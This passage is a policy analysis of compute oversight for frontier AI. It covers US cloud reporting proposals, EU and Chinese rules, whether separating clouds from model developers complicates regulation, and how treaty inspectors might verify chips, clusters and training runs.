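Its cost estimate was even wider, from about $0.27 million to $172 million a year. That is roughly $11,000 per firm in the low scenario and $93,000 in the high one. The high scenario assumes that each firm checks 1,000 new accounts a year instead of 100, and revises its identity programme three times a year instead of once. In the low scenario, checking new accounts makes up only 28% of the cost. Most of the rest goes on writing, updating and certifying the programme, which each firm must do however few customers it has.

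In September 2024 the same department proposed a second rule. It would have required quarterly reports from American developers on their training runs, and from owners of computing clusters on their clusters, if these exceeded the thresholds in President Biden's order of October 2023 (Executive Order 14110). The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed either threshold. The January rule's count was much higher, at 1,837, because that rule had no minimum size for a cloud.

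The department had made neither proposal final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The January proposal kept part of its legal basis, because its identity checks and the power to restrict accounts came from an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021. Those provisions were not specific to AI. Executive Order 14110 had added the reports on training runs and the duties concerning foreign resellers. When Ramzanali published his separation bill later in 2025, he still treated the identity rule as pending.

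The September proposal carried out an instruction that is no longer in force. The statute behind the proposal, the Defense Production Act, lets the government require information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. But Heim and colleagues had already judged that this was not a sufficient basis for ongoing oversight, and recommended new legislation.

### Current law in the United States, the EU and China

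Without those rules, an American cloud provider's obligations regarding customers who rent AI chips come mainly from sanctions and export controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of parties in China and certain other countries. This duty depends on what the provider knows about the model's purpose, with no compute threshold, and it requires no regular reports.

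Export controls were written for goods that cross a border, and members of Congress have tried to extend them to chips that foreigners use over the internet. A bill from July 2023 would have banned support for remote use of controlled chips by parties in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that it would push customers towards other countries' clouds and waste an advantage of renting, which is that a cloud can end access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would give the Commerce Department power to control remote access, without itself imposing a ban.

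The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or when it becomes clear that it will. The duty applies whether they rent or own their chips. The Act does not require cloud providers to report customers who train these models, so the Commission has no independent record to compare with the developer's notice.

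The EU requires data centres to report their energy performance, for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues describe the rule as covering owners and operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity. At the Abilene campus's ratio of chips to power, 500 kilowatts would support only about 430 H100s, so the threshold is far below anything relevant to frontier AI. The rule applies to companies' private data centres as well as to clouds. But the reports cover electricity, cooling and data traffic, and do not identify customers or training runs.

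China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing internet access and several other services, however little computing the user needs. A separate 2017 law, cited by Heim and colleagues, requires Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work when directed to. The authorities could presumably use this second law to get more information from a cloud provider than its routine identity checks collect.

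### Firms that use their own chips

Duties based on having a customer do not apply when a company trains a model for itself on its own chips. The Department of Commerce defined a cloud service as one "offered to a consumer". Google offers nothing to a consumer and opens no account when it trains a model this way, so the January proposal would not have required a report. The September proposal would have covered Google because it applied to developers and owners whether or not anyone rented anything.

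The table compares the two proposals with the broader duty that Heim and colleagues recommend for every large compute holder.

| Situation | January 2024 proposal | September 2024 proposal | Duty on every large compute holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer rents from an American cloud | The cloud reports the run | The cloud reports only its cluster | The cloud checks the developer and its use |
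| An American developer rents from an American cloud | No report on the run | The developer reports the run, the cloud its cluster | The cloud checks the developer and its use |
| An American developer uses its own chips | No report | The developer reports both | The developer keeps and checks its own records |

Heim and colleagues address the gap by defining a "compute provider" as any firm with enough chips, including one such as Meta that mainly supplies itself. They say a company should not be able to avoid the rules by describing its use as internal. Egan and Heim also favour covering internal use, but note that this would probably need additional legal authority in the United States, because the 2021 order concerns only companies that offer computing as a service.

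Long leases fall between cloud rental and ownership. The January definition describes customers who typically do not control the underlying hardware. Anthropic reportedly has five-year leases on some of its chips, and if it also runs the machines, the lessor may not count as a cloud. The building's owner would be even less likely to count. As developers take over more of their own sites, a rule that covers only cloud customers will apply to less of frontier AI development.

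A broader definition produces a report but no independent record to check it against. If the cloud and the developer are separate companies, an official can compare the developer's account of a training run with the cloud's billing records, but if they are the same company, both documents come from one source, which may have a reason to make them agree. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for this situation. Enforcement is also different because a firm is unlikely to cut off its own access, so the authority would have to give the order to the developer itself.

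### Customers of several clouds

A threshold that applies to each cloud provider separately can miss a large customer. If a developer rents from several providers, each sees only its own share, and every share may be below the threshold even though the total is above it. This can happen even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything, since Anthropic and Meta both rent openly from several suppliers. Banks have long dealt with customers who deliberately split a large transaction to keep each part below the reporting limit.

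One remedy is to record a customer's rate of use as well as its total. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days averages about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A customer working at that rate is on course for a reportable total, even if it spends only two weeks on a particular cloud before moving to another. Heim and colleagues therefore want clouds to estimate both figures, so that a cloud can report a customer with a high rate of use even if the customer leaves before reaching the reportable total.

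The other remedy is to pool the records so that someone can add up the shares. Cloud providers could do this among themselves, but they are competitors, so American antitrust law may restrict what they tell each other about customers. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a statutory exemption. They find some encouragement in an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies could properly share information about cyber threats. Cryptography could also limit what the providers reveal. Private set intersection, for example, lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without disclosing the rest.

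Under the January proposal, cloud providers could have sought an exemption from the identity rules by running an approved programme against abuse. The Department of Commerce would have counted it in their favour if they joined a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing, which would also have shared tools and expertise with smaller providers. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs.

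Alternatively, each cloud could report to the authority, which would add up each customer's compute. Competitors would then learn nothing about one another's customers. But the clouds would have to report customers well below the main threshold, because a total that leaves out the small shares is useless, and the authority would receive many more reports about harmless work. Both kinds of pooling also require the clouds to calculate compute in the same way and to recognise when two differently named subsidiaries belong to one owner, which is why the unique identifiers and ownership checks at the start of the process matter so much.

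In 2024, Heim and colleagues were not very worried about this gap. They argued that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the next one's training across more than ten clouds to keep each share below it. Few clouds had the capacity, and splitting a run among so many would be slow and hard to conceal. This argument depends on the threshold staying close to the frontier and on large clouds remaining scarce. If either changes, oversight will depend more on pooled records.

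## Does separation multiply the actors a regulator must monitor?

Compute oversight is easier when there are few firms to oversee, and structural separation turns one firm into two. That suggests a general argument against separation:

1. Oversight is manageable because few firms hold frontier compute.
2. Separating clouds from model development would increase the number of compute holders.
3. Every additional holder gives the regulator more work, or makes it more likely that something goes unreported.
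4. So separation would weaken oversight.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Separation always increases the number of firms, but it may not increase the number of compute holders. The two increases are easy to confuse, and a small invented industry helps to distinguish them.

### Nine companies become thirteen

Suppose an industry has nine companies. Four are integrated firms, each with a cloud and a frontier model. Three are independent clouds with no model, and two are independent developers with no chips. A regulator's list then has nine legal entities. Seven hold compute (the integrated firms and the independent clouds), and six develop models (the integrated firms and the independent developers).

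A new law now requires full separation. Each integrated firm becomes a cloud company, which takes all the chips, and a model company, which takes none. There are now thirteen legal entities, but still seven compute holders and six developers. The reason is simple arithmetic:

legal entities = compute holders + developers − integrated firms

Before the law, the two lists contained 7 + 6 − 4 = 9 distinct companies. Afterwards they contain 7 + 6 − 0 = 13. The total rises because the four integrated firms used to appear on both lists and now no company does, but neither list has become longer.

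Separation also changes the relationships between companies. Any of the seven clouds could serve any of the six developers, which makes 42 possible pairs. In four of these, the cloud and the developer used to belong to the same firm. After separation, all 42 pairs consist of separate firms, so any compute a developer uses comes with a contract, an invoice and a customer for the cloud to identify.

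The four divested developers might then build their own data centres, which Ramzanali's draft bill would allow as long as they rented nothing out. That would raise the number of compute holders to eleven but leave the number of legal entities at thirteen, because companies already on the regulator's list would own the new chips.

Suppose instead that the law requires a horizontal break-up, in which the four integrated firms stay in the model business but each must sell half its cloud as a new, independent company. This also produces thirteen legal entities and eleven holders, but the four additional holders are clouds that anyone can rent from.

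| Situation | Legal entities | Compute holders | Developers | Possible cloud–developer pairs between separate firms | Firms using their own chips for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 9 | 7 | 6 | 38 | 4 |
| Full separation | 13 | 7 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| Full separation, then divested developers build | 13 | 11 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
| Each integrated firm sells half its cloud | 13 | 11 | 6 | 62 | 4 |

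The count of seven holders after full separation depends on every chip going to the cloud company. A real divestiture might split the chips, since Google uses about half of its running capacity itself. If each model company kept the chips it was already using, there would be eleven holders on the first day. Ramzanali's draft would permit either outcome.

### What there need to be few of

The claim that a small number makes oversight manageable has good support, but writers on the subject often count something other than compute holders. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could regulate much of frontier AI because the compute sits in relatively few data centres. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023, but a change of owner doesn't change the number of data centres. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration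 Implications of Foundation Models*, report an argument by AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, but separation doesn't change the number of developers either.

The number of cloud providers matters most for catching customers who split a training run across several of them to stay below a reporting threshold. A customer using seven providers can use almost seven times the threshold without being reported. Heim and colleagues were not very worried about this, because they expected a next-generation run to need about ten times the threshold, so a customer would have to split it across more than ten providers to avoid reporting.

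In the invented industry, their reasoning holds before and after separation, since the number of clouds stays at seven. It fails, at least in theory, if each of the four large clouds sells off half its business. A developer could then spread the run over eleven clouds, each supplying about 91% of the threshold amount. All eleven would need that much spare capacity, which is unlikely if three of them are small. Still, unlike separation, a horizontal break-up moves the industry towards the situation that Heim and colleagues considered impractical.

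Data centres that developers build for themselves take no customers, so they don't make splitting easier for anyone else. The risk is that the owner trains a model there with no outside cloud provider to report it.

### Whether divested developers would buy chips

Separation therefore increases the number of chip holders only if the new model companies acquire chips, which they would have a financial reason to do. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a guide to AI competition policy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft get computing power from their own clouds at marginal cost, while other developers pay a premium to rent it. A divested Gemini business would face that premium and could avoid it by building its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic began as renters and are now moving into sites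 they control, which suggests that large developers find the move worthwhile.

But OpenAI and Anthropic are doing this without any separation law, so some of the increase in holders would happen anyway. Suppose every developer in the invented industry eventually owns chips if the law allows it. Without separation, there would be nine holders: the four integrated firms, the three independent clouds and the two independent developers. A rule like Ramzanali's would result in thirteen: seven clouds and six developers. A rule that banned all developers from owning data centres would leave only the seven clouds. Separation could therefore add four holders or remove two, depending on whether developers may own data centres.

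Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX are the American companies that both rent out large amounts of compute and develop large models. Separating them under Ramzanali's draft would add at most four chip holders, if each model business then bought its own chips. Meta would not count unless it started selling capacity. The proposal would therefore probably increase the number of holders in the long run, but the increase would be small, and any sensible regulator would already be watching the companies involved.

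### New clouds after separation

A larger increase could come from new companies entering the cloud business. In the invented industry, separation would lead four big developers to buy compute on the open market. That might persuade investors to back new clouds they would not have backed while those developers all used their owners' chips. Each new cloud would be another compute holder, another legal entity and another possible supplier for all six developers.

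The claim that separation would produce more clouds is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed. Corrigan explains that data centres cost a great deal to build and that established clouds benefit from economies of scale and network effects, so some researchers think cloud computing may be a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several). If they are right, new clouds would take a long time to appear, and the market might then consolidate again. He also cites the arrival of CoreWeave and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, and the renewed success of Oracle's cloud, as signs that entry is possible. All three happened while Amazon, Google and Microsoft were integrated, so they show that new clouds can succeed without separation, but not whether separation would produce more of them.

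The 1956 antitrust settlement between the US government and AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, is a partial parallel. It barred AT&T from entering any industry outside telecommunications and made it license its patents for free. According to Corrigan, economists found that follow-on innovation in other fields rose by 15%, and that small and medium-sized companies produced a significant share of the new patents. However, the economists attributed the increase to the free licenses. Separating a cloud business from a model business gives newcomers nothing comparable, because they would still have to buy their own chips and find electricity for them.

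Oversight itself could discourage companies from entering the market. Vipra and Korinek point out that complying with regulation has substantial fixed costs, which large companies can more easily afford. Heim and colleagues also worry that rules on compute could keep smaller firms out and leave the hyperscalers with more power. A regulator should therefore expect fewer new cloud providers if it imposes stricter duties on them.

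Corrigan thinks making existing clouds compete is more practical than encouraging new ones. He suggests requiring clouds to be interoperable and banning the fees they charge customers for moving data out. Those measures would not change the number of holders but could increase the number of contracts. Ramzanali, who wants similar rules, gives the example of a life science company that already uses Amazon's cloud. It could analyse its business on Microsoft's cloud, train models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and then run them on Google's cloud. A regulator would need records from all four suppliers to find out what the company was doing, whether or not any of them had its own model business.

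### What each addition costs

The premise that every additional holder means more work or more risk treats all holders alike. A rough formula for the regulator's annual cost shows why they differ:

cost = *e* × legal entities + *s* × sites + *k* × contracts + *m* × internal arrangements

Here *e* is the cost of dealing with one company, including reading its reports, checking its ownership and asking it questions. Inspecting one site costs *s*, and reviewing one large contract between a cloud provider and a developer costs *k*. The last term covers firms that train models on their own chips, where *m* is the cost of checking one such firm without an outside supplier's records.

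| Change | Legal entities | Sites | Contracts | Internal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | +4 | No change | +4 or more | −4 |
| Full separation, then divested developers build | +4 | More, if the sites are additional | No change or more | No change |
| Each integrated firm sells half its cloud | +4 | No change | No change or more | No change |

The additional legal entities would probably add only a modest amount of work. Under the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, for example, companies would have had to send quarterly reports and answer the department's questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary. If an integrated firm filed one combined report each quarter, the nine companies in the example would send 36 reports a year. After separation,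 thirteen companies would send 52. Those reports would cover the same seven sets of clusters and six developers as before, so the department would not have much more to read.

Separation has no immediate effect on the cost of inspecting sites. Another part of Ramzanali's bill might even lower that cost by having the government designate cloud computing as its own critical infrastructure sector, which would let the Department of Homeland Security track important assets such as data centres. Inspectors could use a list of those assets regardless of how many companies owned them.

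The number of contracts could change more. Suppose the two independent developers each rent from three clouds, which makes six contracts. If each of the four divested developers rents only from its former sister company, there will be ten contracts in total. If they each rent from three clouds too, there will be eighteen. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively easy to detect a training run spread over several data centres when one provider operates them all, because that provider can see the whole run. With several providers, someone has to combine their records.

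But separation ends the four internal arrangements, which are hard to check. Heim and colleagues, who are among the leading advocates of compute oversight, see a strong incentive to collude on false reporting both inside integrated firms and in close partnerships between a cloud provider and a developer. They suggest that antitrust law could help oversight by limiting such partnerships, which would be a mild form of separation.

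If each divested developer uses one cloud, the regulator's costs change by 4*e* + 4*k* − 4*m*. Separation therefore saves money when *m* is greater than *e* + *k*, meaning that checking one firm's internal use costs more than dealing with one additional company and reviewing one additional contract. If each divested developer uses three clouds, *m* has to be greater than *e* + 3*k*. Neither of the American proposals from 2024 took effect, so there are no measured values for the formula. *m* is probably the largest of the three, because inspecting a firm's own records on site takes more effort than comparing two sets of documents, but that is a guess. The saving also disappears if the model companies later build their own data centres, because the regulator would then have thirteen companies to deal with and the same four internal arrangements as at the start.

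A horizontal break-up does not produce the saving, since the four firms still train on their own chips. It also makes records harder to pool. Seven clouds that share information directly with one another need 21 links, and eleven need 55, although they need only seven or eleven if they all report to one authority. The two halves of a former cloud would also be competitors, so information that used to stay inside one company would pass between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on cooperation between AI developers, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation, and quotes an earlier acknowledgement of the problem by the American antitrust authorities. The same fear could affect clouds asked to compare their customer lists.

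### Easy to watch but hard to discipline

The comparison so far assumes that fewer companies are better for the regulator, which is true for gathering information but not always for enforcement. Punishing a company that breaks the rules is harder when no other company can do its work.

Suppose that each of the four large clouds in the invented industry has 20% of the rental business, and the three small ones share the remaining 20%. If the regulator suspends a large cloud, the other six have to take on 25% more work (20 divided by 80), and they may not have enough chips. A large cloud that knows this can expect the regulator to threaten suspension but never carry it out.

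Existing clouds also support much besides AI. Ramzanali describes incidents at the largest clouds that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Every major American federal agency now uses the government's programme for authorising cloud services. Ramzanali also cites an investigation that found Microsoft had used staff in China for nearly a decade to support a cloud product that many agencies, including the Department of Defense, relied on. Suspending that product as a punishment would have disrupted the government's own work.

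Being a cloud customer weakens the government further. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that when the public sector depends on a few cloud companies, it can face higher prices, worse service and delays, as has happened with defence contracts. It recommends publicly owned cloud infrastructure. A public cloud would add one more compute holder to monitor, but agencies could switch to it if the regulator had to act against their supplier.

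Large companies may also influence the rules themselves. Vipra and Korinek expect a concentrated AI market to worsen regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, because each company has more money at stake and more reason to lobby. They report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put duties on the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the companies that supply them. Big Tech companies also lobbied the American government, hoping it would influence European decision-makers. A regulator with complete information about five companies can therefore still be unable to get a strict rule adopted.

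These are serious objections to relying on a few very large holders, but separation addresses only part of them. A divested cloud would keep the same customers and the same 20% of the market, so suspending it would cause just as much disruption. Selling half of each large cloud would help more, because each half would have 10% of the market and the rest of the industry would need to take on only a ninth more work if one closed. However, it would also make it easier to split a training run across clouds.

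Separation would help when the developer is at fault, because a regulator could fine a model company heavily, or even close it, without endangering a cloud that hospitals use. It might also divide the industry's lobbying. Cloud companies would prefer that reporting duties fall on developers, developers would prefer the opposite, and each would have reason to tell officials what the other could manage. An integrated firm has no such disagreement to make public. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers, identifies a related advantage in having several regulators, since they give the government several sources of data and expertise. But separate cloud companies and developers could still agree to oppose a rule that both disliked.

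Regulators also have penalties short of suspension. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing compute providers, as governments already license operators of other critical infrastructure, and tying their access to the newest AI chips to compliance. A cloud provider that could not buy new chips would fall behind its competitors, but its existing customers would be unaffected. An authority could also bar a provider from accepting new AI customers above a certain size. Such penalties address the lack of substitutes more directly than separation would, although a captured regulator might never use them.

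The same lack of substitutes can be useful to someone who wants to slow AI development. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short essay from an AI research group, imagines an industry with one company at each stage, including one that makes chips and another that trains models. Any of them could slow progress if it thought AI was becoming dangerous, because the others could not replace it. The essay therefore favours few companies at each stage and different owners for different stages. This is consistent with separating clouds from developers but opposed to breaking up the clouds. The scheme needs only one cautious company. But if the sole cloud was not cautious, it could ignore the regulator, knowing that nobody could replace it.

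### Competition to ask fewer questions

The main objection to having more holders is that clouds might compete by being lenient. A cloud earns its money from the customers it is supposed to check, so if two clouds offer the same chips at the same price, a developer with something to hide will choose the one that asks fewer questions. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* identifies the same danger in its own proposal, where private regulators that sell their services to AI companies may help those companies cheat. Researchers have measured this kind of competition among inspectors in other industries. Vipra and Korinek warn of a similar problem among developers, where a highly competitive market could start a race to the bottom and make monitoring difficult.

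Separation could strengthen this pressure even if the number of clouds stays the same. In the invented industry, only two of the six developers choose between suppliers at the start, while the other four use their own firm's chips. After separation, all six can choose, so the clouds compete for three times as many large customers and have more reason to accommodate them. In return, the regulator gets an outside company checking each of the four developers that previously checked themselves, even if that company is reluctant to upset its customer.

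The number of customers per cloud probably matters more than the number of clouds. If each of the six developers rents from three suppliers, the eighteen contracts average about 2.6 per cloud with seven clouds, but only 1.6 with eleven. A cloud with one large customer may not survive if it reports that customer and loses the contract, whereas a cloud with five could survive losing one. Here too, breaking up the clouds is riskier than separating them from developers.

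A cloud also needs some discretion in applying the rules to be lenient. It can decide how hard to look into a customer's owners, but it can't easily misstate how many chips it has rented out, because an inspector can compare the figure with its invoices. If every cloud in a country has to report based on chip numbers, a developer gains little by looking for a more lenient one there, but it might still go abroad. Heim and colleagues expect some governments to offer lighter rules to attract investment, much as Ireland has attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Moving would be slow and expensive for a developer tied to its own firm's data centres, but one that rents could move when its contract ended.

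## What treaty inspectors would have to count

A treaty binds states, and each state then has to make the companies on its territory comply. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, Congress passed a law in 1998 to bind American firms, and the Commerce Department wrote regulations to go with it. Splitting Google into a cloud company and a model company would therefore not add a party to an AI treaty, but it could add work for inspectors, depending on whether they count companies, sites, chips or training runs.

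No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, so the evidence here comes from proposals. They differ mainly in what inspectors would count and what the firm running the machines would have to do.

### Sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system built on counting chips. An international body would keep a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced enough chips. Control software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of part of the model held in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Whoever trained the model would keep a record of the training, including the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model.

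Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the company would have to produce the training record that led to it. The two sides would then check that the record is genuine by rerunning short segments of training on a small, isolated cluster that both trust. Shavit had no provably secure method for this last check and left it as an open research problem.

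Inspectors need to find only one chip that worked on a forbidden run. Suppose they want a 90% chance of doing so within 30 days of the run's end. When the run uses a small share of the owner's chips, Shavit's formula reduces to:

chips inspected per year ≈ 2.4 × chips owned ÷ chips needed to complete the run in a year

If a random sample contains 2.3 chips from the forbidden run on average, there is a 10% chance that it contains none. Only about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved a fingerprint during the 30 days, so inspectors need slightly more, and 2.3 ÷ 0.95 is about 2.4. A run of roughly 10²⁵ operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. An owner of 100,000 H100s would therefore have to present about 770 chips a year. (The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because fingerprints from the first half look like those of a legal run.)

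The formula does not include the number of owners. If the seven chip holders in the invented industry each owned 100,000 H100s, inspectors would check about 5,400 chips a year. That number would stay the same if a break-up spread the 700,000 chips over eleven holders.

Shavit worries that several owners might each contribute a few chips to one secret run, perhaps on their government's orders, so that an inspection of any single owner would probably miss it. The solution is to sample all chips at the same rate, as if they had a single owner, which means inspectors can't skip the small owners. Splitting a run among owners then doesn't make it harder to detect, since the run needs just as many chips wherever they are.

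Shavit estimated that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take 232 inspectors, each doing 1,000 a year. Those chips equal 30 million H100s, 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Raising the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would cut the inspections to about a tenth. The estimate doesn't include the work of checking training records. Many chips in use in 2023 also lacked the security features that the system requires.

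### Inspecting sites and developers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse. Two of them involve visits to data centres and AI developers. At a data centre, inspectors compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, check that total computing power is within the agreed limit, and read the chips' activity logs. At a developer, they review code and training records and interview staff. An integrated firm would receive both kinds of visit. After separation, the cloud company would receive the data-centre visits and the model company would receive the developer visits, so the number of visits would not have to change.

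A data centre could falsify its logs, and a developer could move forbidden work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. Moving the work is effective against inspectors who rely on a list of developers, but less so if they also check what every large cluster is doing, because the unregistered organisation still needs chips.

Under the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), organisations that own or use thousands of high-end AI chips would have to declare their clusters and what they ran on them. Inspectors would then have to check four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that known clusters did no undeclared work, and that nobody had hidden a cluster. A cheater will exploit whichever check inspectors do worst, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the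 chance of catching it with that check.

After separation, a cloud's billing records could help inspectors check what known clusters were doing, but could not help them find a hidden data centre. Suppose inspectors would catch 80% of false declarations and 50% of hidden clusters. If independent cloud records raised the 80% to 95%, a state planning to cheat could still build a hidden cluster, if it could afford one, and face the same 50% chance of being caught.

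Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to carry out all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Cheaters will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. The other methods could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

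In this design, Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. Selling half of a cloud could therefore split one cluster above a size threshold into two below it. Separating the cloud business from the model business would leave the cluster whole if the cloud company kept all the chips.

### A register of every cluster

The strictest design is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead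 the coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared site, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and get approval before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until the treaty body had arranged to certify their destruction.

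Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their 8-bit speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster of that size would be of little use for forbidden training.

Such a low threshold could cover a very large number of clusters. In Epoch AI's data, about 3.3 million H100-equivalents had no known owner at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 200,000 clusters of 16. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The four companies that separation added to the invented industry would hardly matter compared with a possible 200,000 clusters.

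The draft also limits the number of sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger declared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the treaty body could make it consolidate further. If divested developers bought their own chips, consolidation would reduce the extra work for inspectors, because several owners can keep chips in one building.

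Each site's operator would accept continuous monitoring and might have to declare what the chips were doing. Inspectors could have some of that work rerun to check the declaration. Before a training run that needed approval, the state would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the treaty body decided it could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

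### When the owner and the user are different firms

An integrated firm can meet all these demands without deciding which part of the company is responsible. When one company owns the chips and another trains the model, the state has to divide the duties between them. Not all the designs do this explicitly, but the table shows what the most natural division would be.

| Design | Owner of the chips or operator of the site | Developer |
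|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Runs the fingerprinting software and presents chips for inspection | Keeps a record of each training run |
| Wasil and colleagues | Admits inspectors and shows them chip identifiers and logs | Opens its code and training records, and makes staff available for interviews |
| Baker and colleagues | Declares its clusters | Declares its models, data and code |
| Scher and colleagues | Accepts continuous monitoring and declares what the chips are doing | Supplies code and data for approval |

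At the Abilene campus, inspectors might need the cooperation of the building's owners as well as Oracle and OpenAI. A treaty would give inspectors rights against the host state. The state would need a law requiring each company to give them access to its premises or records, and the cloud provider would presumably write matching terms into its customers' contracts. Some of the newest research does not cover these arrangements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, assesses only whether verification is technically feasible and does not consider legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

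The companies would also have different secrets to protect. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The report examines this problem for five families of possible agreements.

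Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns data centres less sensitive than information about how the data centres are used, which includes a developer's models and algorithms. A cloud provider with no model of its own could therefore admit inspectors at less risk to its business than Google could. But the most valuable secrets in its data centres would belong to its customers, and the state would have to override any customer that refused access.

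Confidential computing might reduce the conflict, because inspectors could run an agreed test on the developer's encrypted model and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions. Shavit suggests removing the selected chips' storage and taking the chips to a neutral inspection site, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. In a rented cluster, the cloud provider could hand over the hardware, but the customer would temporarily lose the use of it.

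The number of customers at a site probably matters more than who owns it. Every fingerprint from a single-user site leads to the same developer, while the fingerprints from one chip at a shared site could belong to several customers. Shavit's system needs a training record for every fingerprint inspectors find, even one from a small run, because they can't otherwise tell a small run from part of a large one. A hospital that trained a small model on a rented chip might therefore have to keep records for treaty inspectors.

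Shared sites also complicate monitoring from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at a data centre's link to the outside world. Unless one developer uses the whole site, someone has to work out which traffic belongs to whom, possibly among hundreds of customers. The MIRI draft asks states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated hardware for a similar reason, although its drafters accept that mixing is common and that changing it could be more trouble than it is worth.

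Separation could make the inspectors' job easier or harder. If a divested model company leased an entire campus, inspectors would have a site with only one user, even though another company owned the chips. If it rented from three general-purpose clouds instead, they would have to distinguish its work from that of many other customers.

### How far the nuclear and chemical comparisons hold

According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether someone has opened a container. That is about two cameras and 33 seals per facility. In 2023, there were only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4, according to Sastry and colleagues.

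The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. Putting two at each of those 140 data centres would take 280 people, the same as the number of active IAEA inspectors in 2021. Occasional visits would need fewer staff but leave long gaps between inspections. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and at that rate visiting all 140 data centres once would take nearly eight years.

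Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 weapons production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects plants that make toxic chemicals and their ingredients, more intensively where the chemicals are more dangerous. Inspectors can visit at short notice if another state suspects a violation. An AI treaty could copy both practices, with inspectors focusing mostly on a few large clusters.

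The comparison is weaker when it comes to what inspectors can see. A broken seal shows that someone may have moved nuclear material, but a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Shavit notes that permitted and forbidden training can use identical hardware and differ only in code and data. Inspectors also have to keep monitoring a data centre because it stays in use, whereas they have little left to check at a chemical weapons plant once a state has destroyed it.

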